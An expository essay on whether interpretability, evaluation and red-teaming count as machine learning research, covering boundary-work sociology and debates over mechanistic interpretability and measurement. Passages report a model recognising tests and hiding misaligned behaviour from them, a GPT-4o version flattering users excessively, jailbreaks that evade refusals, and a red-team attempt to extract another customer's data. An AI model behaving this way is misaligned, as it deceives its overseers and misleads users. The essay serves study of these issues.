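# Whether interpretability, evaluation and red-teaming count as machine learning research

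## What the three kinds of work are and what the label "research" decides

Interpretability, evaluation and red-teaming are three kinds of technical work on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Interpretability is the attempt to explain how a trained model produces its outputs. Evaluation measures what a system can do or tends to do, and includes the study of how to measure it well. Red-teaming is the attempt to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Together they make up much of the technical side of AI safety, the effort to reduce the risks of AI systems. People in and around the field disagree on whether this work is research and, if so, whether it belongs to machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs which learn their behaviour from data. Some call it engineering, others testing or philosophy. The answer matters in practice because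 conferences, funders, employers and governments treat research differently from other work.

### The work itself

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a huge collection of numbers that an automatic training process sets. A person can learn almost nothing by reading them one by one. Suppose a model answers "Rome" when a user asks for the capital of Italy. An interpretability researcher could record the intermediate values the model computes on the way to the answer, find the ones that seem to represent "Italy", replace them with the values from a question about France, and see whether the answer changes to "Paris". If it does, the researcher has some evidence of where in the computation the model represents the country. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) contrast such studies with older work on explainable AI, which tended to give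 coarser results, such as a picture of the parts of an input that most affected the output. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model through its internal parts, aims at a fuller causal account, and they call it a subfield of machine learning. The term also refers to a community that grew up around this work after 2020.

Evaluators mostly study a model's behavior rather than its internals. A simple evaluation gives a model 200 chemistry questions with known answers and reports the share it gets right. If the questions and scoring rule are standard, so that anyone can use them to compare models, the set is a benchmark. Safety evaluators measure how capable a system is of producing harmful output; Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention hate speech and instructions for making dangerous chemical compounds. Evaluators also have to worry about what psychologists call construct validity, the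 degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model might do well on the chemistry questions because they were in its training data, and its score would then be poor evidence of chemical knowledge.

In red-teaming, the tester plays the attacker. She might pose as a bank customer and try to get the bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance by pleading, lying or phrasing requests oddly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini class red-teaming as one sort of evaluation. Anyone who tests resistance to attack has to specify a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and a red team picks one close to the setting in which people will use the system. The results still differ in kind from a benchmark score. A red team can prove that a weakness exists by finding one successful attack, but not that there is none, even after a hundred failed attempts.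 And since testers go looking for failures, their success rate is not an estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter one.

### Research, engineering, testing and philosophy

People use the words "research", "engineering", "testing" and "philosophy" loosely, so this section uses working definitions. Research is inquiry aimed at knowledge that is new to the field and holds beyond a single case. Engineering is designing and building something to meet a requirement. Testing is using an established procedure to learn how a particular item performs. Philosophy is work on concepts and arguments, for instance on what would have to be true of a model for the word "deceive" to apply to it.

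A single project can contain all of these. For example, a team that wants to know whether a model deceives its users has to work out what deception means for a system that may have no beliefs, and build software that runs and stores thousands of conversations. Running the finished test on a later model is testing, while investigating whether the scores predict deception outside the laboratory is research.

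Anyone who must assign each project to one category therefore has to make a choice that the project does not settle. The survey form in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) divides research on safe and ethical AI into technical, normative and sociotechnical areas. It lists evaluation and interpretability under "technical", along with proofs, and philosophy and conceptual work under "normative". It has no entry for red-teaming. The team member who spends her mornings on the concept of deception and her afternoons on the test has to name one area as primary, though she can add a second. Harding and Kirk-Giannini divide the field differently and count much philosophical work on AI as safety research, in a non-empirical branch.

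The line between research and engineering is also awkward because safety work uses engineering's standard of proof. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats mechanistic interpretability as one sub-area of alignment research, and red-teaming together with safety evaluation as another. (Alignment is the problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of very capable systems compatible with human values.) In Navaie's account, this research has to show that hazardous behaviour is absent and put a bound on the worst case, whereas mainstream AI research shows that an ability is present and reports the average. A benchmark score of 99.9% then matters less than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Certifiers of aircraft and medical devices reason the same way. If Navaie is right, a study can be research by its subject and still need the kind of evidence expected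 of engineers. A reviewer looking for a new result and a regulator looking for a bound on failure could judge the same study very differently.

### Three invented cases

Real projects differ from one another in too many ways at once to show what a given rule turns on. Three fictional ones are easier to hold steady:

1. A circuit study. Two people find the model components behind one behaviour (the "circuit") and check the finding by switching those components off.
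2. A pre-release evaluation. An outside group runs an unreleased model on 100 tasks over three weeks and writes a report.
3. A red-team exercise. Ten testers log 400 attempts in five days and use no new method.

The circuit study looks most like research by the working meanings above, because the two people have a hypothesis and an intervention that could refute it. Its weak point is that the finding concerns one behaviour of one model and may not carry over to any other.

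The evaluation looks more like research if the group had to design the 100 tasks or argue that they measure the right thing, and like testing if the tasks came ready-made. The developer may also keep the report confidential, which matters only to some gatekeepers.

The red-team exercise is the hardest to call research. Each tester uses known techniques and makes an average of eight attempts a day. But the 400 logged attempts are data, and someone who later searched them for patterns might well be doing research.

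### What hangs on the label

A journal or conference that accepts only research must decide whether a submission qualifies, and may send it to a separate track with its own call for papers and review criteria. A research funder can pay only for what its rules count as research. Employers use the word in job titles, and a "research scientist" may have more freedom than an "engineer" to choose problems and publish results. Many countries give firms tax relief on research and development, so a tax office has to judge whether a red-team exercise qualifies. Legal protection matters most to red-teamers, because their work can involve breaking a product's terms of use or bypassing its security controls. Where the law or a company's policy protects good-faith research, a tester whose work falls outside the definition may lose their account or be sued.

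The label also has a less formal effect on who has standing in policy debates. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that disciplinary boundaries affect who is seen as an expert and who joins public and political conversations, as well as what researchers read, whom they work with and how they judge one another's work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect these effects to be stronger where journals, funding bodies and university departments are organised around the boundary. Navaie notes that decision-makers rely on the research record when they authorise deployment, allocate money or set policy. Even good work may never reach them if nobody writes it up as research.

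*Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (Tao and Varshney, 2021) applies to machine learning a sociological distinction that fits this list, between symbolic and social boundaries. A symbolic boundary rests on a shared definition of the field and gives its members a collective identity. A social boundary governs access to resources, including status, legitimacy and visibility. A red-teamer could think of herself as a researcher, and have colleagues who agree, and still get no grant. Conversely, an engineer may earn the firm a research tax credit without caring whether the work is called research.

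### Boundary-work

Philosophers have long looked for a property that all science has and nothing else does. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that observation could refute a theory. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) instead asked how people routinely draw the line in practice. For example, school administrators include chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Gieryn stressed that such decisions have material consequences, because money and careers are open only to people accepted as scientists.

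Boundary-work is Gieryn's term for what scientists do when they publicly emphasise selected characteristics of science (its methods, values, people or way of organising work) to place some other activity outside it. He identified three goals that make scientists likely to do this.

The first is expansion into territory that another occupation claims. Gieryn's example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall described science as empirical and practically useful when his rival was the Church, but as theoretical and noble apart from its uses when his rivals were engineers. Brewers, he said, had learned from experience which conditions brought them success, but not why. From 1866 to 1882 he advised the Board of Trade on lighthouses and pressed for more fundamental research, but the Board preferred its engineers'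 advice, and he resigned in protest.

The second goal is to keep authority and resources within one group by excluding rivals who also claim to be scientists. Gieryn calls this monopolization, and it is also commonly called expulsion. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists attacked phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. They argued that its theories were too vague to test and that its champion, George Combe, appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts. Combe replied that the experts had already made up their minds, and told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. He failed to get the university's chair of logic or a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Physiological psychologists later took over some phrenological ideas without accepting the phrenologists as fellow scientists.

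The third goal is to protect autonomy. In August 1982 the US Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optics meeting that Soviet scientists were attending. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported on such controls the following month. The panel separated basic research from its military and industrial applications and attributed the leaks to the applications, in order to keep the government out of university laboratories. It also argued for more funding by crediting the same basic research with America's technological lead.

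Gieryn did not accuse any of these people of bad faith. Science is both pure and applied, so each description was partly true, and people's interests guided which one they used. He also expected the same style of argument between disciplines and specialties within science, which is closer to the present case. An evaluation group could honestly stress practical use to a government and general knowledge to a conference. If a group gains from calling its work research, that is therefore weak evidence that the work is not research, but it is a good reason to ask which features the speaker is stressing and whose work the speaker is contrasting it with.

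The boundaries of a field can also change. Tao and Varshney describe a study of nanotechnology in which the early communities first broadened the definition of the field and welcomed newcomers. Service providers, entrepreneurs and university scientists claimed membership as resources became available. The founders then saw this as a threat to their identity and resources, so they narrowed the definition and began to enforce it.

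### Jurisdiction

Gieryn mainly studied public argument. Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, studied which occupations end up with which tasks. In his 1988 book on the professions, he called the link between a profession and its work "jurisdiction". An occupation claims control of a kind of task, and the state, clients and universities recognise or refuse the claim. A later review of the book, also titled *The system of professions*, describes two ways such contests can end. One occupation may take over work from another, as psychotherapists did from the clergy, or the two may negotiate a division of the work, as lawyers and accountants did. Abbott counts an occupation as a profession only if it can use abstract knowledge to take on new problems and define them as its own.

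Library cataloguing is Abbott's most suggestive example for thinking about evaluation. It was a specialized skill of librarians until they codified it, and then it passed to clerical staff. The same may happen with benchmarks. The people who design one decide what to measure and how to score it, but once they have written down the procedure, a junior engineer or a script can run it. Whether running a benchmark counts as "research" may therefore change over time. Abbott also observed that the elite of a profession gains standing by keeping its distance from practical work, as physicians leave much of the treatment to nurses. If that holds in AI laboratories, the title "researcher" could reflect rank as well as the content of the job. In the reviewer's judgment, the theory can indicate where occupations will fight over tasks, but not who will win.

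### Gatekeepers and kinds of evidence

A gatekeeper is a person or body that decides whether work counts as research for some purpose, and gatekeepers may disagree about the same project. A statistical office may apply the OECD's Frascati criteria, under which research and development must be novel, creative, uncertain, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. A conference reviewer may ask only whether the result is new and interesting to attendees. The red-team exercise could fail both tests and still qualify for legal protection for good-faith research, if that protection depends on the testers' purpose and conduct rather than novelty.

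Whether research counts as *machine learning* research is a further decision, and it is often made crudely. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts 69,290 papers accepted at ten venues between 2020 and 2025 by where they appeared: 76.5% machine learning, 21.1% natural language processing, and 2.5% ethics and society. Under that scheme, a red-teaming paper counts as machine learning if it appears at ICML, a machine learning conference, and as natural language processing if it appears at ACL. Researchers' own view of their field is another guide, but it may differ from an outsider's. Tao and Varshney classified interpretability under machine learning and society, yet observed that many interpretability researchers did not think of their methods as having a societal side.

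Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the manifest concept of a thing, which people believe they are applying, from the operative concept, which determines how they apply it. Written rules, and what researchers say in surveys and interviews, are good evidence of the manifest concept of research. Hiring decisions and publication and review records come closer to showing the operative one. Philosophical arguments bear on which concept people ought to use, but cannot show which one they do use. The history of earlier disputes shows who had the power to settle a boundary and how they did so, but not that they settled it correctly.

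Publication records leave out rejected papers, confidential pre-release reports and red-team logs that nobody thought of submitting. They can show that a paper has the label "research", but not that the work behind it meets the standards people associate with science. Navaie read ten alignment papers, three on red-teaming or safety evaluation and two on mechanistic interpretability, and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The papers had a single coder, and with a sample of ten, the true share citing such a check could be as high as about 28%, the upper end of Navaie's 95% confidence interval.

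## Arguments over whether interpretability is science, engineering or philosophy

People who call interpretability a science usually argue from what a neural network is, those who call it engineering from what the work is for, and those who call it philosophy from the concepts it uses. All of these arguments could be sound for the same project, so much of the dispute is about which standard to judge the work by. Most of the dispute concerns mechanistic interpretability, and it intensified in 2025, when a leading team gave up part of its programme and publicly explained why.

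### Studying something nobody designed

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the scientific case. The paper opens a series called "The Strange Science", and its argument goes roughly like this:

1. People choose a network's architecture and training data, but an automatic process finds the procedure by which the trained network solves a task. Nobody designed that procedure.
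2. Anyone who wants to know the procedure must therefore discover it as a naturalist would, by observing, making conjectures and trying to refute them.
3. Inquiry of this sort is science, even when people made the thing under study.

Interpretability is an unusual science because a network is also a mathematical object. A researcher can read every number in it, repeat any experiment exactly and change any part, which no biologist can do with a cell. But the researcher can't tell from the numbers alone what procedure the network carries out. Interpretability researchers therefore experiment to understand mathematics they already have, whereas physicists look for the mathematics behind what they observe.

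The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts starts from a seemingly opposite premise. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he writes that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so they should be easier to understand than organisms. The two premises are compatible if people designed the architecture and the training process but not the procedure that training produced.

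The third step is the weak one. A mechanic tracing a rattle also observes, conjectures and tests, but she learns about only one car. A circuit study counts as research in the sense used so far only if its finding holds beyond the model studied. There is some reason to hope that it will. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review evidence that networks with different architectures and training data come to represent things in similar ways, and that the similarity grows as models get larger and better. They also warn that the result depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

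Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation of a network as mechanistic interpretability only if it is about the model itself, refers to things that are really inside it, traces causes step by step, and is falsifiable. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. Suppose a researcher proposes that a model adds two-digit numbers by adding the units, carrying, and then adding the tens. The proposal is behaviourally faithful if it predicts every answer, even if the model has memorised all 8,100 sums. Explanatory faithfulness is stricter. It requires the intermediate values that the explanation predicts at each layer to closely match those the model computes there, for inputs from a stated distribution. The carrying explanation would fail this test if the model had memorised the sums.

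This standard assumes that the model contains a procedure people could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture and accept that the whole project is intractable if it is false.

Simon and colleagues, who published in April 2026, are more reserved about the field's scientific progress. They want a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics, and they judge that mechanistic interpretability "remains largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgment than on simple laws. The field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description. Researchers also tend to assume that a concept corresponds to a direction among the model's internal values, or that a circuit sits in an identifiable part of the network. Simon and colleagues want theorists to work out when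 such assumptions hold.

None of this excludes interpretability from science. Simon and colleagues compare it to biology and their own programme to physics, and they think it is naturally qualitative because meaning is hard to express mathematically. As an example, they invite the reader to write down a function that tells dogs from cats given only pixel values. They distinguish more sharply between science and engineering. In their view, applied deep learning is engineering, with progress measured by benchmarks, while a scientist of deep learning contributes to collective understanding and should feel no need to add a performance gain to a paper. On that view, a circuit study with no practical use could be excellent work.

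### Judging the work by what it helps people fix

The engineering view, which has roots inside the field, rejects that last point. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) surveyed methods for explaining the insides of networks and valued them for identifying problems, fixing bugs and improving basic understanding. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the survey, has since put much more emphasis on practical use. He argues that people interpret a model to achieve something else, such as a safer or more accurate system, so an explanation is not more valuable just because it is mechanistic. He thinks they should compare an interpretability tool with every other tool that serves the same end, including ordinary ones like measuring accuracy or looking through the training data.

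Casper illustrates this by imagining how two researchers might respond to a real failure from 2015, when a Google image classifier labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. One researcher traces the neurons involved and publishes a careful hypothesis about them, but the hypothesis fails when a colleague edits the model accordingly and the model starts labelling gorillas as humans. The other knows nothing about the network's insides but notices that the training data contains few Black people, so she adds more and retrains the model, which mostly solves the problem. Casper made up both outcomes, so the story shows that the simpler method could work better, but not how often it does.

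Even if Casper is right, interpretability could still be research, because engineering has research of its own. Someone who invents a method for finding faults and shows that it beats the alternatives on many models has learned something new and general. But the standard of success would change. The two people in the hypothetical circuit study would have to show that their finding helps someone do a job better than an alternative that takes less effort, which they could not show by switching off a few components.

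Potts describes a sceptic who goes further than Casper, holding that AI is an engineering discipline and that engineering is guided by concrete results rather than anything as nebulous as understanding. A milder version is that theory can wait because, at this early stage, trial and error takes fewer resources. Potts replies that engineers depend on theory all the time. Structural engineers need models of wind shear, and epidemiologists need genetics. He thinks doubting a particular new theory may be sensible, but doubting theories in general is a bad long-term bet.

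Potts also disputes the claim that interpretability has produced no results. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method of tracing a network's outputs back to its inputs to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. Later, the discovery of induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text, led to improvements in a rival family of architectures. He also credits interpretability "in a broad sense" with better ways of encoding word order, which helped models handle much longer texts. But to include that last example, he counts informal analysis guided by intuition as interpretability. The field has obviously been useful on so wide a definition, and a sceptic who doubts the value of finding circuits could accept nearly all of his reply.

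Potts defends interpretability, but when he applied the engineer's standard in 2025, he did not think the field had yet come close to making AI safer. His example was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes through free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, none of this required analysing the model's internal circuits. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large red teams in the near term and invest in interpretability for when behavioural tests stop working.

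### The criticism from complexity

Potts answered sceptics in general. Three months earlier, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott had made a more specific case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, whose behaviour arises from countless weak interactions. Scientists who study such systems start from higher-level patterns, as meteorologists forecast weather without tracking molecules. A frontier model's parameters fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to omit almost everything, including the rare cases, where the risks often lie.

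The length of the explanation required is a serious objection to explaining a whole model at once. It is a weaker objection to explaining one behaviour, since a short account of how a model adds numbers can be correct even if no short account of the entire model exists.

Besides drawing analogies, Hendrycks and Hiscott point to interpretability's past results. They describe a 2021 study that found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model. The pattern vanished when the researchers switched to another dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months analysing Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found components that seemed to carry out one task, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should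 get fewer resources.

The list goes beyond its target by including saliency maps, the input-highlighting pictures of older explainable AI. Hendrycks also recommends his own method, representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. The article reports that he and his colleagues have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. The article contrasts this top-down approach with bottom-up work, whose appeal it attributes partly to mathematically inclined researchers' taste for neat explanations. Both approaches study a network's internal values, so Gieryn's account of boundary-work gives a reason to look closely at the contrast.

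Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the charge that the field is reductionist, because mechanisms exist at many levels. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as one step in a larger mechanism or ask how the firing itself works, and neither account is more mechanistic than the other. They seem right about what "mechanism" means. But if high-level patterns can be mechanisms too, representation engineering may itself be mechanistic interpretability, and Hendrycks would get much of what he wanted, though under a different name. Their argument also doesn't explain the poor results.

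### Google DeepMind's change of direction

The most influential results came from within the field. Through 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked largely on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal values as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a long list. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept a person would recognise, but nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to check the latents against. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe testing the method on detecting harmful user requests, a task that could be useful in its own right.

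The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal values. The team expected a probe built on a few latents to do better on unfamiliar data because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, some of which hid the request behind jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) that the probes had not seen. The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on these test examples. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar examples. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

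The team's standard came from engineering, but their test was good science. Their hypothesis made a clear prediction, which failed. The one success was that the latents helped them spot accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training requests, though they thought they could plausibly have found these in other ways. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on tasks where the autoencoders had at first looked promising. The two results are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

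The team announced only that it would put basic research on sparse autoencoders aside for the moment, and said explicitly that it did not think the method was useless or that everyone should stop working on it. The newsletter edition of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article nevertheless said that DeepMind was deprioritising its work on mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The edition on the magazine's website correctly describes the narrower change.

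A wider change came late in 2025, and Nanda, who leads the team, presented it in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The accompanying post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explains that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead work on problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the range of human abilities) turns out well. The team would measure progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests on present models that stand in for goals nobody can test yet.

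The post's main example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 model showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's internal values on two contrasting prompts, used it to suppress that recognition, and saw misaligned behaviour in roughly 8% of cases. They only partly understood what was happening inside the model, and this simple method worked better than sparse autoencoders. The post acknowledges that a researcher who intervenes in this way must still show that the new behaviour is not a side effect of the intervention.

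The team says no when asked whether all this is still mechanistic interpretability, and adds that the label is unimportant. Groups rarely say this about their own field, and it is some evidence against the idea that people always defend a field's boundaries when resources are at stake. But the team had a secure employer, so it could ignore the label with little risk. A doctoral student who has to send a paper to the right reviewers may not be able to.

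### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he describes as his personal opinion. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program with printed messages. Each message gives a little information and can mislead, while a proper debugger exposes many wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks that knowing why a safety method works is the best guide to whether it will keep working in future systems, which may be very different from today's.

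Gao argues that researchers can measure progress in ambitious interpretability. To test a circuit, they can replace everything outside it with average values and see whether the model still performs the task. A well-known 2022 circuit for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison somewhat favours the new method, because his team trained special models to be easy to interpret. He also reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures proposed so far.

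A commenter on Gao's post replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that guaranteeing even one answer about it would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter also saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if Gao would settle for explanations that are only more reliable than the alternatives. Gao can still defend a weaker position, which is a bet that detailed explanations of small models will eventually make explanations of large ones more reliable.

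*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to how the DeepMind team judges research. It argues that if interpretability must always beat methods that need fewer resources on a practical task, the work that survives will be chosen for winning those comparisons rather than for producing understanding. The team had partly anticipated this objection. They note that a proxy task can test understanding itself, as when one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. The two camps have yet to settle how much of what Gao wants to know could ever be tested this way.

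### What it would take to find a lie

Williams and colleagues argue that such questions are partly philosophical. Mechanistic interpretability relies on concepts like "feature", "mechanism" and "deception", and what an experiment shows depends on what those words mean. They argue that the field would progress faster with help from philosophers, who have spent a long time working out the possible meanings. One of their three examples is detecting deception from a model's internals.

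On a standard philosophical view, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false, and lying means asserting something one does not believe. A model can say something false by mistake or in fiction without doing either. A lie detector that works from a model's internals therefore needs something in the model that plays the role of a belief, which a researcher can compare with what the model says.

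In an invented experiment, a researcher gives a language model 1,000 simple statements, such as "Oslo is in Norway", and trains a linear probe on the model's internal values to separate true statements from false ones. The probe is right on 94% of new, similar statements, so something in the model correlates with truth. But it might instead track whether a sentence resembles ones that are common on the internet. To check, she tries negated statements, such as "Oslo is not in Norway", and accuracy drops to 55%, little better than guessing. After she adds negations and other varied sentences to the training data, the probe reaches 92% on kinds of sentence it was not trained on.

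That is better evidence, and it may be all an engineer needs. If the probe stays accurate in deployment, it can serve as a monitor that takes little compute, whether or not the model uses what the probe detects. The finding is also research by ordinary standards, since it is new and others can repeat it. But it does not meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability, because it does not identify a cause.

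To test for causation, the researcher takes 500 statements that the model has called true and shifts the model's internal values along the probe's direction, towards "false". The model now calls 410 of them false. As a control, she makes shifts of the same size in random directions, and only 15 answers change. She can then claim that the probe's direction affects the model's answers, which the correlation could not establish, however accurate the probe.

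The intervention has limits too. She has not shown how the model computes the direction or what later layers do with it, so she has not yet achieved explanatory faithfulness. A negative result would have been even harder to interpret. Networks often compensate when researchers disable a component (self-repair), and the DeepMind team lists this among the reasons interventions fail to give clean information. It is also not obvious that she has found a belief. The direction might represent what most people would say, and the model might use it only when someone asks whether a sentence is true.

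Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to detect from a language model's internal state whether a statement is true, and titled their 2023 paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". Two philosophers, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, found that existing probes generalised badly, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce suitable behaviour. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets to address the poor generalisation, and intervened on the model to test whether such states affected its output. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers' criticism directly informed this work. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for belief in language models, which a representation can satisfy to different degrees.

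The episode is good evidence that a conceptual argument can improve an experiment, but weaker evidence that the field needs philosophers, since an attentive engineer might have asked for the same intervention. Williams and colleagues consider this objection and reply that interpretability researchers can do philosophy but lack the training, and risk reinventing what philosophers already know. Most of them work in or with a centre for the philosophy of AI at the University of Copenhagen, so they have a professional interest in this conclusion. They also ask philosophers to learn enough of the technical work to be useful.

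### Philosophy as a way of thinking about risk

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used "philosophy" in a different sense in 2022, when he contrasted an engineering approach to AI risk with a philosophy approach. Researchers who take the engineering approach start from problems they can observe in current systems and expect to get worse, while the philosophy approach involves reasoning about very advanced systems, often through thought experiments. By this measure, Levinstein and Herrmann were closer to the engineering approach because they tested probes. Gao's worry about future systems unlike today's is closer to the philosophy approach, although he works on small networks. The DeepMind team shares his worry but takes the engineering approach, using the best stand-in that a current model offers.

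The choice of approach also affects who counts as working on AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour what they call the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue against reserving the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems, and against treating the field as a branch of safety engineering. They observe that people often leave out researchers who study algorithmic bias, misinformation or privacy, or treat them as marginal. Under the Safety Conception, these researchers belong in political discussions of AI safety alongside those who study catastrophes.

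If AI safety is defined by its aim, two teams could run the same circuit study, one to make models safer and the other out of curiosity, and only the first would be doing AI safety. Both might be doing machine learning research. Potts advises the interpretability field to diversify away from safety. Under this definition, that would put more of its work outside AI safety, even if its methods stayed the same.

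### What argument alone cannot settle

The deepest disagreement is over whether AI reasoning runs on processes people can grasp, which nobody knows yet. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the idea that it does a mere assumption, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture. Each side has reasons for its guess, but only attempts to find such processes can show who is right, and the failures so far are hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues admit that they can't easily tell a fundamental flaw in sparse autoencoders from one that somebody will fix.

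How long to keep trying is partly a matter of priorities. The DeepMind team wants its work to produce useful results within about ten years. Someone with more time, or who values understanding for its own sake, could accept all the team's results and still choose Gao's programme. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives one reason to choose it that has little to do with safety. He notes that models predict DNA and protein sequences well, but in ways that often give biologists no insight, and that interpretability might recover what the models have learned.

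Even a reviewer who agrees that the hypothetical circuit study is science might reject it because it lacks a comparison with a simpler method.

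## Arguments over whether evaluation and red-teaming are research or testing

Few people deny that evaluation is useful, but they disagree about whether an evaluator learns anything that a good quality-control department would not. In the simplest case, she runs a model on tasks that someone else wrote, applies a scoring rule that someone else chose, and reports a number. She knows in advance what form the answer will take, and it concerns one version of a product, which the developer may replace within months. This is testing by the working definition above, and it looks much like the routine testing that tax rules exclude from research and development.

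People who call evaluation a science of measurement can accept all of this and still argue that AI evaluators do not yet have an established procedure to follow. A hospital technician can measure blood sugar routinely because chemists worked out long ago what blood sugar is and how far to trust the instrument. Nobody has done the same for "reasoning" or "harmlessness", so anyone who reports a model's score for either relies on a claim about measurement that still needs a defence.

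### Calls for a science of evaluation

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, argue that fixed benchmarks have doubtful validity and that improvised case-by-case studies rarely scale. They take three lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals: metrics must apply to real-world performance, researchers must keep refining them, and the field needs institutions and norms. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a harsher criticism, that the field is less rigorous about measurement than other sciences, and proposes a formal theory that would make results comparable. Other researchers are borrowing from educational testing. The references in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) include a textbook on putting different tests on a common scale and a 2026 report by the US National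 Institute of Standards and Technology on statistical models for AI evaluation.

These papers call for a science of evaluation, which suggests that one does not yet exist and gives some support to the view that evaluation is testing. The industries that Weidinger and colleagues admire also do a lot of plain testing once someone has worked out what to test.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal, in a position paper whose title calls evaluation "a social science measurement challenge". Social scientists have spent decades measuring things like democracy and media bias, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Wallach and colleagues think "reasoning" and "stereotyping" are concepts of the same kind, and they illustrate the social scientists' method with the example of a language model that may produce text demeaning to social groups.

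The evaluators start with a vague idea that covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". They first narrow it to an explicit definition, which the paper calls systematization. They might choose three groups and a list of linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and define the amount of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur. They then build the instrument by choosing annotators, writing their guidelines and deciding how to combine their counts. Finally, they apply it to a sample of the model's output and check whether the results mean what they are supposed to mean.

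That last question is about construct validity, and no single check can answer it. A colleague might notice that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs. The evaluators could compare their counts with those from another instrument for the same concept, which should agree. They could also compare their counts with a general measure of hostile text. If these agree almost perfectly, the instrument may be detecting hostility whether or not it is aimed at a group. They could also test whether the counts predict something outside the measurement, such as whether the user's request mentioned one of the groups.

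According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often go straight from a vague concept to an instrument for measuring it, without first defining the concept precisely. The crowdworkers who helped build two popular stereotyping benchmarks worked from only a loose definition, so they had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same authors, explores whether AI tools can help define concepts, because doing so takes so much effort.

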